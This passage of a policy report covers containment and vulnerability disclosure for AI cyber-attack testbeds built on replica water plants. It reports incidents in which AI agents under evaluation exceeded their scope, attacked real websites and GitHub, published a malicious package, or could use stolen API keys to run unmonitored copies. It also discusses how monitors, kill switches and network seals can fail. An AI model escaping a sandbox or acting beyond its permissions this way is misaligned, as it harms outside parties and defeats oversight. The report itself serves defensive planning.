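Automatic stops can distort the results. Suppose a monitor raises one false alarm in every 100 hours of agent activity. About one in seven runs lasting 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy) would then end because of a false alarm, and the agent would look weaker than it is. On virtual machines, the host can freeze the whole range while a person checks the alarm and then resume the run, but a physical plant cannot be frozen in the same way.

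The duty officer who has authority to halt a run needs written criteria for doing so. OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop a run after the June alert. The US agencies recommend defining incidents and near misses in advance, scoring their severity and holding drills. An officer who is in doubt should stop the run, because repeating it costs perhaps $168 in computing.

An officer also has to be on duty while agents are running. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned activity on a Saturday, and staff discovered it on the Tuesday. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from a Saturday to a Monday. On the example range, ten runs on each of the twelve copies would take about 1,850 hours of agent time. Running one agent at a time would require 231 eight-hour shifts of supervision, but running ten at once would require only 24, over nearly eight days. The host should therefore run agents concurrently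 and never leave one running after the last shift ends.

Halting an agent may not stop the work it has started. It may have delegated tasks to other agents, scheduled a program for later, or set one to start if the agent's signal stops. Lu recommends keeping a protected record of everything each agent sets in motion, which a shutdown controller uses to cancel tasks, disable schedules and withdraw permissions. The controller has to remove programs that wait for a lost signal first, because halting the agent would trigger them. It cannot recall messages that have already left the range. The Australian guidance also recommends short-lived credentials and rehearsals of emergency shutdown. If a program from the stopped run is still active after a rehearsal, the record is incomplete.

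### After a run

Once the logs are outside the range, the host destroys the machines the agent used and builds new ones from a clean copy. The US agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. The host also has to rebuild the mirror and other shared services, because agents at OpenAI used a shared software service as a message board. To check that the wipe worked, staff can put a harmless marker file on every machine beforehand. If a marker is still there when the next run starts, something an agent left behind may be there too.

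The host then searches every transcript, which records what the agent read, wrote and did. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluations, after the fact. It later scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan picked out. This search found all four known incidents again.

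Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that catches only 40% of such cases would still do so about one time in 40. A testbed can measure its search more precisely by hiding a few dozen invented violations among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. It should also check that the number of transcripts searched equals the number of runs started, since Anthropic's first review overlooked a whole set.

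When staff discover a new kind of violation, they should also search earlier runs for it. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for this reason. Outsiders may notice a problem first, so the US agencies recommend a way for affected people to report it. If they report something the host had not seen, both the live monitoring and the search missed it.

After a serious incident, testing stops until someone decides it can resume. Under the US guidance, executives should take part in that decision once they know the risks. Before resuming its highest-risk cyber tests, AISI tightened its internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, with support from the NCSC. By 1 October AISI was able to resume most of its evaluation work, although it described these changes as a first phase.

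Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and moved its high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation. It resumed the external tests after setting rules for its partners. AISI's pause lasted about two months. With a pause of that length, the example range's plant would lose at least five of its 31 visits a year.

### How much of the internet to allow

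AISI had a good reason to give its agents open internet access, since testing a model without it may understate what the model could do for criminals. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities grew. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, and it now requires a positive reason for giving any agent internet access.

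Security experts interviewed by Alspach (2026) for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* said that ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the strongest models, which may need air-gapped ranges with no outside connection.

Testbed staff can cut the AI attacker off from the internet and still supply some of what it would find there. They can copy tools and manuals in advance, create fictional public information about the target, and imitate the outside servers and email accounts an attacker would use. People are the hardest part to imitate, since a scripted employee will not be suspicious or careless in the way a real one might be.

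| Arrangement | What the attacker loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed range, no mirror | Every tool and manual that staff did not install | Escape through a flaw in the seal |
| Sealed range with a mirror | Web searches and anything newer than the copy | The mirror becomes a way out |
| Mirror plus a simulated internet | Realistic people, and some realism if the agent spots the imitation | The same, with more machines to secure |
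| A person fetches files on request | Speed, since each request may take hours | The person approves something harmful |
| Download-only access to listed sites | Most of the web, and every account or service it would need to set up | A flaw in the gateway, or a badly chosen site |
| Open internet with live monitoring | Only the runs that the monitor stops early | The monitor acts too late and real people are harmed |

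Download-only access needs rules that restrict what the agent may do on each approved site. AISI's agents did much of their damage through GitHub, and Mythos 5 published its malicious package on a public software registry. Almost any list of approved places to get tools would include both kinds of site, and both accept uploads, so a list alone would have permitted the worst of both incidents.

Anthropic's August rules allowed internet access if the company and the evaluator could reliably detect and halt out-of-scope runs. In October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

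For a shared testbed, the mirror with a simulated internet is the best default. AISI tests models to learn the most they can do, whereas the testbed's members want to know whether their defences work. Open access is also more dangerous for members, because each copy on the example range has a real counterpart, while AISI's targets were fictional. An agent that searched for the real system might find its controllers exposed to the internet, as many controllers were in July 2026.

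The host can estimate how much the seal lowers an agent's success rate by recording every request that the mirror could not meet. Suppose an agent reaches the pump controls in 9 of 30 sealed runs, and in 12 of the 21 failures it had requested something the mirror lacked. If all 12 would have succeeded with the missing item, the rate would rise from 30% to 70%, so the host should report that range to the utility. Staff can then add the missing items and repeat the runs to narrow the range. This method will miss some cases because an agent that concludes it has no internet access may never make a request.

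### Pumps, safety systems and vendors' links

An agent on a replica plant can do physical harm without escaping the testbed. It could run a pump dry, overfill a tank or raise the pressure until a pipe bursts, possibly with staff in the room. The NIST, NSA and CISA guidance lists unauthorised control of physical equipment and unauthorised contact with outsiders as examples of incidents.

Protection for staff and equipment must not depend on any computer the agent can reach. An emergency stop should cut the power directly, a relief valve should open under pressure alone, and a float switch should stop a pump when the tank is full. Engineers should test each of these while the controllers are giving the wrong commands, to confirm that it would still work if the agent took over the controllers.

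Plants may also have a safety controller, which shuts the process down when a reading becomes dangerous. If a utility has connected that controller to its main control network, a real intruder might reach it, so the test should let the agent try. The replica therefore needs both a copy of the utility's safety controller, which the agent may attack, and the host's own safety system, which is not connected to any network. If the host's system has to intervene, staff should record the run as damaging, since the real plant would not have had that protection.

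Stopping the agent does not stop the plant, because the controllers keep running their stored programs, including any changes the agent made. Before anyone restarts the pumps, staff should reload each controller from a trusted copy and check that the loaded program matches it.

Physical damage can cost more than running the AI. In the invented series of 30 runs, nine took the process outside its safe limits. If three of those nine each broke a $5,000 pump, a hundred runs at that rate would break ten pumps and cost $50,000, about three times the $16,800 that computation for the same hundred runs would cost at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. A worn pump also makes later runs hard to compare with earlier ones. The host should try destructive attacks on a virtual copy first and keep cheap, replaceable parts for the few attacks that need real equipment.

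A vendor's remote link may be the most dangerous connection in the building. Manufacturers and contractors use such links to maintain equipment, and an agent that followed a live one out of the replica could reach every real plant on the same service network, which may be hundreds. The host should disconnect the real link and remove any built-in modem. A survey for radio signals inside the building can reveal unrecorded modems. The host should then connect the equipment to an imitation of the vendor's system. Leaving the link out would hide a likely way in, since several of the water utilities attacked in July had similar networks supplied by outside contractors.

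Some equipment may not work without its vendor's link, and the utilities will want to know that. Australian authorities have told essential services to be ready to isolate systems for three months, according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*. A utility that cannot run its replica for a week without the link is unlikely to be able to run the real plant without it for three months.

Putting AI agents on live control networks would remove the need for a replica, but also most of these protections. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026) summarises discussions among financial firms, which generally regard direct deployment into production networks as riskier, particularly with cyber safeguards removed. The firms are exploring isolated copies instead, and accept a trade-off because a model closer to the real system may find weaknesses earlier. The case for isolation is stronger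 for a water plant than for a bank, because the plant can flood a street.

### Where the model runs and who keeps the logs

The range can be air-gapped only if the model runs inside it. The host can load an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, onto its own computers. A closed model normally runs on its developer's servers, so the range needs at least one outside connection. The developer could install the model at the host's site, but the testbed would then have to protect a frontier model's weights as well as the utilities' settings.

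If the model is remote, a relay outside the sandbox should hold the key to the developer's service and pass only model traffic. Anthropic asks its partners to keep such keys outside the test environment, because an agent with the key could run more copies of the model without the harness or the monitors. The US agencies highlight this risk. The host can check for it by comparing the tokens the developer billed with the tokens the harness recorded. If the developer billed for more, something is using the model outside the harness.

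The example range could use closed models on the virtual copies, where a relay is easy to monitor, and open-weight models for physical runs under a complete air gap. The physical results might then understate what the strongest attackers can do. To reduce this problem, staff could take an attack that a closed model had already devised on a virtual copy and replay it on the plant.

Each run should leave three records: the harness's log of actions, the gateway's log of traffic and the developer's record of what the model received and produced. The host should keep the first two where neither the agent nor the team running the attack can change them. The developer will have the third if the model runs on its servers, so the contract should set how long it keeps the data and guarantee outside investigators access after an incident. Staff should replace the utility's name with a code name before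 anything reaches the developer. If the three records don't match, at least one is incomplete or someone has altered it.

Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked all three of the incidents it first reported, so running a model without them removes a useful safeguard. The host has to turn classifiers off for many attacks, but it can keep the developer's standing instructions and escape monitors in place and remove either one only when a test requires it. Staff should also use separate accounts for unfiltered models, with access that expires when the test series ends. Anthropic is building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with protections that are too weak.

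The host's own AI assistants need limits too. Under Lu's rule, neither the agents under test nor those that prepare tasks or review results may alter the controls or the evidence. Lu also proposes that teams sharing a testbed reuse evidence that its controls work. The example range's host could test the outer boundary thoroughly once, then check only what differs for each utility, such as its addresses, passwords and vendor links. It would have to repeat the full test whenever the boundary changed or a stronger model arrived. Lu leaves to future research how a team can tell which old findings still apply.

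## Handling the flaws the testbed finds

When an agent on the example range reaches the pump controls through a flaw nobody knew about, the host has a working attack on equipment that real plants are using. Keeping the agent inside the range does not protect those plants. Somebody has to confirm the flaw, tell the maker and the owners, protect the plants until a repair exists and check that the repair works. This process can be very slow, as the software industry learned in 2026.

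### Finding flaws has become faster than fixing them

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The report gave examples of repairs, such as the 271 flaws that Mozilla found and fixed in one version of Firefox, but it did not give the total number of repairs, so nobody outside the project can say what share of the 10,000 the partners have fixed.

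The best figures on repair come from a separate search. Anthropic also scans open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. The public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps for this work showed these totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
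| Candidates that the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that maintainers had heard about, some of them unreviewed | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers had answered | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a lower count from Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, or about 4% of those reported. Garrity could not reconcile the two totals.

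Some of the shortfall is due to timing. Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger between September and November, so many maintainers had had only weeks to respond. But the queue is growing. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 26,153 candidates and 421 patches in September. By 2 November, the totals had risen by 11,813 candidates and 208 patches, or about 57 new candidates for each new patch. Many of the candidates will turn out to be wrong or trivial, but somebody still has to check them.

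Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. His suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic both sells the models and supplies the counts. But Garrity's figures make repair look even slower than Anthropic's do, so the dispute does not weaken the case that repair is the bottleneck.

Companies patch their own code much faster. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A testbed is in a worse position than either group because the host finds the flaw, the manufacturer has to repair it and the utility has to install the repair.

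### Confirming a flaw and finding who has it

Staff should treat a flaw reported by an agent as unconfirmed until they have checked it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Poireault writes that Stenberg had analysed 34 of them and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Anthropic's outside firms, by contrast, confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Both results could be right, because Anthropic sends some maintainers reports that no firm has checked, and the firms count a finding as valid even if it is a duplicate or the maintainer does not intend to fix it.

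Severity ratings need checking too. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. At a water plant, an engineer who knows the process should do the rating, because a flaw that is trivial on a display screen may be dangerous on a chlorine pump.

On the example range, an engineer who did not run the attack would reset the replica and repeat the attack from the log. The engineer would then try it on a real controller from the bench, since an emulated controller can have flaws of its own. The flaw might be a mistake in the manufacturer's code, which needs a patch, or a bad setting at one utility, which that utility can correct the same day. Some controllers carry out any command that reaches them because their designers included no way to check who sent it. A patch can't fix that, so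 the owner has to isolate or replace the device.

Next, the host checks whether the flaw is new by searching CVE, the public catalogue of numbered flaws, and the manufacturer's notices, and by asking CISA. Duplicates are common. Garrity counted 1,654 among the 7,349 ledger entries, and his September analysis found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If a patch already exists, the remaining work is to get owners to install it.

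Finding every affected product is harder, because manufacturers use many of the same software components, and a flaw in one could affect products from several of them. Anthropic's dashboard, for example, lists a high-severity flaw in open62541, free software that lets industrial devices exchange data through a common protocol. The host should ask the manufacturer which other models use the same code, and try the attack on every controller on the bench, including those of the three utilities with different equipment.

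Nobody is likely to have a complete list of the owners of an affected controller. The manufacturer knows its direct customers, while distributors and contractors know many of the rest. CISA can scan for controllers exposed to the internet, but the scan will miss those behind a utility's firewall, which an intruder could still reach after breaking into the office network.

### Rules on telling and withholding

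Coordinated disclosure means telling a product's maker about a flaw privately and publishing only after a fix or a deadline. According to Anthropic, the software industry's convention is to publish 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch, which gives users time to install it. CERT/CC, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated disclosures for decades, normally publishes 45 days after the first report whether or not a patch exists, though it makes exceptions. These deadlines exist because makers would otherwise have little reason to hurry, but they have no legal force.

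A US government testbed also has to consider the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence and military use. The White House published the current charter in November 2017. It covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. An agency that finds one submits it with a recommendation to a board, whose members come from the intelligence agencies and civilian departments such as Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security. The NSA runs the secretariat. The other agencies have five business days to say whether they agree with the recommendation. The board weighs how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful the flaw would be to the government. It can disclose the flaw, restrict it or delay a decision, and it must reconsider a restricted flaw every year.

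The charter presumes that disclosing a flaw is usually in the national interest, but little evidence is public. An unclassified report for the 2023 financial year counted 39 flaws that the government had disclosed, including ten it had kept secret in earlier years. The report did not give the number still secret.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory belongs to the Energy Department, so a flaw found there could enter this process. The charter exempts flaws found through security research if the finder intends to disclose them quickly, and the testbed's founding documents should place all its findings under that exemption. The charter also lets agreements with outside partners restrict disclosure, so the host should refuse any contract that lets an AI developer or equipment manufacturer veto a warning. Both precautions matter more if an intelligence agency has a role in the testbed, because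 such agencies have an interest in unrepaired flaws.

In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to report flaws in their products once they learn that attackers are actively exploiting them. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. The duty covers products already on the market, such as old controllers.

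A flaw that an agent exploits on a replica does not trigger this duty, which covers only exploitation by a malicious actor without the owner's permission. But the testbed's report may lead the manufacturer to search its customers' records and discover a real intrusion, and the 24 hours would start then. Most of the Act's other requirements, including a support period of at least five years for most products, apply from 11 December 2027.

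### Gold Eagle

The June 2026 US executive order created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to handle the large number of AI-discovered flaws. It is housed in the Treasury, with support from CISA and the Pentagon, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Participation is voluntary.

Gold Eagle works inside VINCE, Carnegie Mellon's platform for reporting flaws. Software takes in the reports, checks them, removes duplicates and ranks the rest by urgency. CERT/CC's analysts then decide which ones to take to the makers of the affected products. The clearinghouse is also supposed to pass confirmed flaws and fixes to software vendors, federal agencies and infrastructure operators. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, notes that the clearinghouse does not replace existing disclosure programmes and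 that companies should still report active attacks through other channels.

There is little public evidence of results. At the launch in July, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws, but did not say how many had been received or fixed. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how much value the programme would create. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, said that CERT/CC lacked the funding for enough analysts and that reports could wait weeks or months. She urged the government to set a baseline immediately, because without one nobody would know whether the programme had helped.

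Other specialists questioned whether Gold Eagle was needed. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI security company Corridor, said that the private sector was already doing the work and that the government should restaff CISA. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, expected few people to report to Gold Eagle first, but he thought the government had an important job in telling operators about a flaw and what to do about it. A small water utility needs that help more than a software company does, particularly when the utility cannot patch the flaw.

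The testbed should therefore contact the manufacturer directly and use Gold Eagle to reach owners the manufacturer cannot identify, so that a queue at CERT/CC does not delay the repair. The report to VINCE should describe the effect on the plant and the protection, but not the working attack. Wiley also warns that the law protecting companies that share such information was due to expire on 30 September 2026, so before promising members confidentiality, the host has to check whether Congress renewed it.

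### Why controllers take longer

Even in ordinary software, flaws often stay unfixed when attackers are already using them. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reports that Verizon found organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws they detected from CISA's list of those used in attacks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the security firm Mandiant found patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits, the programs or methods that take advantage of a flaw.

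A patch for a water plant's controller usually has to wait for a planned shutdown, whereas an office can update most of its laptops overnight. If the plant shuts down every four months, a patch waits two months on average and four at most. After installing it, the utility has to restore its own program and check every pump and valve before it can safely send out water. A failed update can leave the town without a working plant.

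Flaws in unsupported controllers are harder to fix, because the vendor will not issue a patch and a replacement may need new wiring, programs and training. A testbed that reported only patchable flaws would leave out some of the flaws its members most need to know about.

### One flaw and nine utilities

Suppose an agent on the example range reaches the pump controls through an unknown flaw in the controller that nine of the twelve utilities use. Each of the nine shuts its plant for maintenance every four months, and their shutdown dates are spread evenly. The manufacturer needs 60 days to write an update.

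| Day | Event (invented) |
|---|---|
| 0 | Three of ten runs succeed through the unknown flaw |
| 3 | Another engineer repeats the attack on a bench controller |
| 5 | A search finds no earlier report, and the host tells the manufacturer and the nine utilities |
| 12 | Runs on the replica show which temporary protection works, and the nine apply it |
| 65 | The manufacturer releases the update |
| 70 | The updated controller has run the replica without a fault, and the host recommends installing it |
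| 110 | The usual date for publishing details arrives, when three of the nine have installed the update |
| 190 | The last of the nine installs it |

The usual deadline comes too early for this equipment. If the host published the attack method on day 110, six plants would be open to attack by anyone who read it, unless their temporary protection held. The host could keep a firm 90-day limit for disclosing that the flaw exists and how to protect against it temporarily, and publish the method only after owners have had one full maintenance cycle to install the update. The manufacturer would still face public pressure on day 90 if it had done nothing.

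The temporary protection might be to disconnect the controller from the contractor's remote link, allow program changes from only one computer, or set a physical switch on the device that blocks them. The host should test any such measure against the agent before recommending it. Staff should also operate the plant with the protection in place for a few days, because operators at a real plant will soon remove a measure that stops the morning dose of disinfectant.

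Whether a utility should wait depends on whether it can apply the protection. The flaw would cost each of the nine utilities an expected $50,000. If the protection removes nine-tenths of the risk, the expected loss falls to $5,000, which is less than the $20,000 cost of an unplanned shutdown. A utility that cannot apply the protection, perhaps because it depends on the contractor's link, still faces the full $50,000 and should shut down early.

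The host also has to decide whether to warn anyone besides the nine members. Suppose 300 utilities use this controller, and an unprotected plant has a 1% chance of being attacked through the flaw over four months if the flaw stays secret. A public notice that names the controller and the protection, but not the attack method, raises that chance to 2% because attackers then know where to look. Publishing the method raises it to 10%. The protection again removes nine-tenths of the risk, and all nine members use it.

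| Choice (invented figures) | Risk to an unprotected plant | Other owners who protect themselves | Expected attacks among 300 plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell only the nine | 1% | None | 2.9 |
| Public notice without the method | 2% | Half | 3.2 |
| The same notice, with telephone calls to owners | 2% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Publish the method | 10% | Half | 16.1 |

On these figures, a notice does more good than harm only if more than about 56% of owners act on it. In Verizon's data, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws known to have been attacked. If the same share of owners acted on a notice, the expected number of attacks would rise to 4.5, and silence would look better. Temporary protection is usually easier than a full fix, so more owners should manage it. But a notice on a website will not reach a town whose operator has other jobs, so most of the benefit comes from the telephone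 calls.

Staying silent would also be riskier than the table shows. The 1% assumes that attackers seldom find the flaw themselves, yet the agent found it in three of ten runs. An attacker with the same model, a similar harness and a copy of the controller would have a 97% chance of finding it in ten attempts. Those attempts would cost about $1,680 if each run cost the same as on AISI's Zero Energy range. The host should record how many runs the agent needed to find each flaw, because that helps show how urgent a warning is. A flaw found in three of ten runs needs a warning within days, while one found once in 500 runs allows more time.

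The host should tell the nine utilities and the manufacturer on day 5, and warn the other owners soon after day 12, once it has a working protection. It should contact those owners through the manufacturer, contractors, CISA and water associations before publishing anything. The three members with other controllers would get the same notice as everyone else.

The other owners don't need to know the attack method. If five people at each of 300 utilities knew it, and each had a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the method would almost certainly get out. Even with five people at each of nine utilities, the chance would be about 20%. That is a good reason to show each utility the full records only of attacks on its own settings.

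To retest, staff first replay the original attack against the updated controller to check whether the manufacturer closed that route. They then let the agent attack freely, because a hurried patch may block one form of the attack but not a similar one. Even thirty failed runs cannot prove the controller secure, so the host should only report the number of attempts. Each of the nine also has to confirm that it installed the update. Anthropic's dashboard carries a similar warning that a patch from the maintainer does not mean users have installed it.

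### Storing the working attack

After the patch, the host still has the exploit, and so does anyone with a transcript of the run, possibly including the AI developer.

The host has good reason to keep the exploit for a while, because it needs to retest the patch and show a doubtful manufacturer that the flaw is real. Once the last of the nine has installed the update, the host could replace the exploit with a written description of the flaw, its effect and the repair. Suppose the testbed finds 20 flaws a year. If the host deletes each exploit after six months, it will hold about ten at any time. If it never deletes any, it will hold 100 after five years. If four of each year's 20 flaws affect unsupported equipment that stays in service, and the host keeps those exploits but deletes the rest after six months, it will hold about 28 after five years.

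Those 28 would interest a hostile government more than all the testbed's other files combined. Moussouris made the same point about VINCE, calling a central collection of unpatched flaws "a juicy target for adversaries". The testbed should therefore keep exploits on a computer with no network connection and require two people to open the store. It should keep the records of which utility uses which equipment elsewhere, so that a thief who took only the exploits would not know where to use them. For unsupported equipment, the host could delete the exploit even though the flaw remains, but a later retest would then have to start again.

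Manufacturers should receive enough information to reproduce the flaw, and a contract should limit how long they keep that information. Other members, regulators and Gold Eagle do not need a working copy of the exploit. Some researchers will want exploits to train automated defenders, and the host can offer them the ones for flaws that owners have already repaired.

The AI developer has an arguable claim to the transcripts, because it could use them to train its cyber classifier to recognise similar attacks and it needs some record in case its model leaves the range. But training a general model on a transcript could reveal part of the attack to every user of that model, and nobody can reliably remove a specific piece of knowledge from a trained model. The contract should bar the developer from using transcripts in training at least until the flaw is public and owners have had time to patch.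 In the meantime, the developer could have a summary of the type of attack for its classifier. After a short period, the developer would delete its copy of the transcripts, and the host would keep a sealed one for investigators.

Secrecy also makes the host harder to check, because outsiders cannot tell whether it reported a flaw promptly or delayed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes a partial solution. For each finding, the company computes a hash, a short code derived from the full text of the report, and publishes it in a ledger. Readers cannot work backwards from the code to the flaw, but once the report is published, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed. A testbed that did this could prove what it knew and when. Each hashed record should include some random text, because an attacker could otherwise guess a short description, compute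 its hash and look for a match.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Two AI companies faced a similar choice on a much larger scale in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described improved attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication put nobody at risk.

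The later findings did concern systems in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to publish. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA had also briefed Britain's NCSC, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid.

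The public learned how to protect systems but not how the attack works. On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods that is designed to resist quantum computers and does not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended. The example range's notice to 300 utilities would likewise name the equipment and the protection without describing the attack.

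Owners of systems with the weak cryptography could switch to an already published standard, whereas a water utility with an unsupported controller may have no alternative except a new controller it cannot afford. A government agency also assured outside experts that the cryptographic discovery was real. A small testbed would have to earn that trust, which is a good reason to let CISA or another body reproduce its most serious findings.

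The government wanted secrecy, and according to VandeHei, officials also asked the companies to pause the work, partly because they feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies did so. The companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Two companies had found weaknesses independently within months, which supports that argument. But an adversary that steals a method doesn't have to find it, so the officials' fear is also reasonable. A testbed can address both concerns by continuing to look for flaws and keeping each exploit only as long as the repair requires.

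## Legal authority and liability

Almost everything an agent does on the example range would be a crime if done at a plant without the owner's permission. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a person who knowingly exploits a previously unknown flaw to get into another organisation's systems breaks US federal and state law.

Permission also has to come from the right owner. In September 2019, police in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested two testers from the security company Coalfire inside the county courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired them, but the county owned the building and had not agreed to the test. Prosecutors charged the two men with burglary and dropped the case the following January.

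### Computer-crime law in the US and the UK

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. It has separate offences for causing damage. Victims can also sue. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), a federal appeals court said they must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, lacked authorisation or exceeded it, and obtained information from a "protected" computer, which covers practically any machine on the internet. Victims must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year, which a few days of emergency repairs would exceed.

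Since May 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which means looking for or fixing a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make products safer. The policy is not a defence in court, and it does not bind state prosecutors or victims who sue. A testbed's host hardly needs it for attacks on its own replicas. It could matter if an attack escaped, but a host that had skipped its containment checks would struggle to argue that it had designed the test to avoid harm.

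In the UK, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to use a computer to gain access one knows is unauthorised, with a maximum sentence of two years. Impairing a computer, even recklessly, carries up to ten years. A 2015 amendment added an offence of causing or risking serious damage, which includes disrupting water or energy supplies, with a maximum of 14 years, or life in the most serious cases. All three offences require that the person knew the act was unauthorised.

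The Act has no defence for well-meaning researchers. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was looking at creating one, and anyone planning a British testbed should check its progress. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that two police leaders used the prosecution over an attack on Transport for London to argue for new court orders against likely offenders. On 19 October 2026, the government also proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. This information would help a testbed, but it would not settle who is guilty when an AI agent breaks into a system by itself.

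### When an agent goes beyond its scope

A human tester who attacks a system outside the scope usually knows it, and the law can punish a knowing attack. When an AI agent attacks such a system, perhaps nobody at the host chose the target or knew about the attack until later.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack, they would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) quotes him and explains that the replacement matters because Justice Department guidance requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit who helped develop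 its research policy, said he would not pursue a Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) charge under present law.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees. He told CyberScoop that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents might do. This is a good argument for finding negligence, which depends on what a careful company would have foreseen. It is a weaker argument for criminal liability, because a company can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that a particular agent is now on another company's server.

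If the example range's duty officer sees traffic reaching an outside company during a run and lets the agent continue, a prosecutor could argue that the officer knew enough from that moment to be criminally liable. The rule that a run stops whenever unlisted traffic reaches the outer boundary therefore protects the staff as well as the public.

Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) discusses the case of Robert Morris, which some people have compared with the 2026 incidents. In 1988 Morris released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed many of the computers it reached. The courts convicted him because he meant the program to get into those computers, even though he had not meant to crash them. A testbed's staff do not intend any access outside the range, so the precedent does not cover an ordinary escape from it.

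The Amazon ruling of 4 August 2026 is the closest a US appeals court has come to deciding who accesses a computer when an AI agent is used. Perplexity, an AI company, offered an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users, and Amazon wanted a court to block it. Judge Smith wrote that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to a person, which includes a company, and that the agent was only a tool. Under the ruling, the users accessed Amazon, even though Perplexity's servers sent the agent its instructions. A testbed's host is in the user's position, so the ruling suggests that the host, rather than the AI company whose servers run the model, would be the one accessing a system.

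The Amazon ruling gives only limited guidance on liability. The court was deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win, and the users had their own Amazon accounts. The judges left open ordinary negligence claims and cases where a company controls its agent more closely. They also applied the rule that courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. According to law firms cited in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, no court has yet decided how to establish intent when a program causes the intrusion.

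### How existing tests divide the risk

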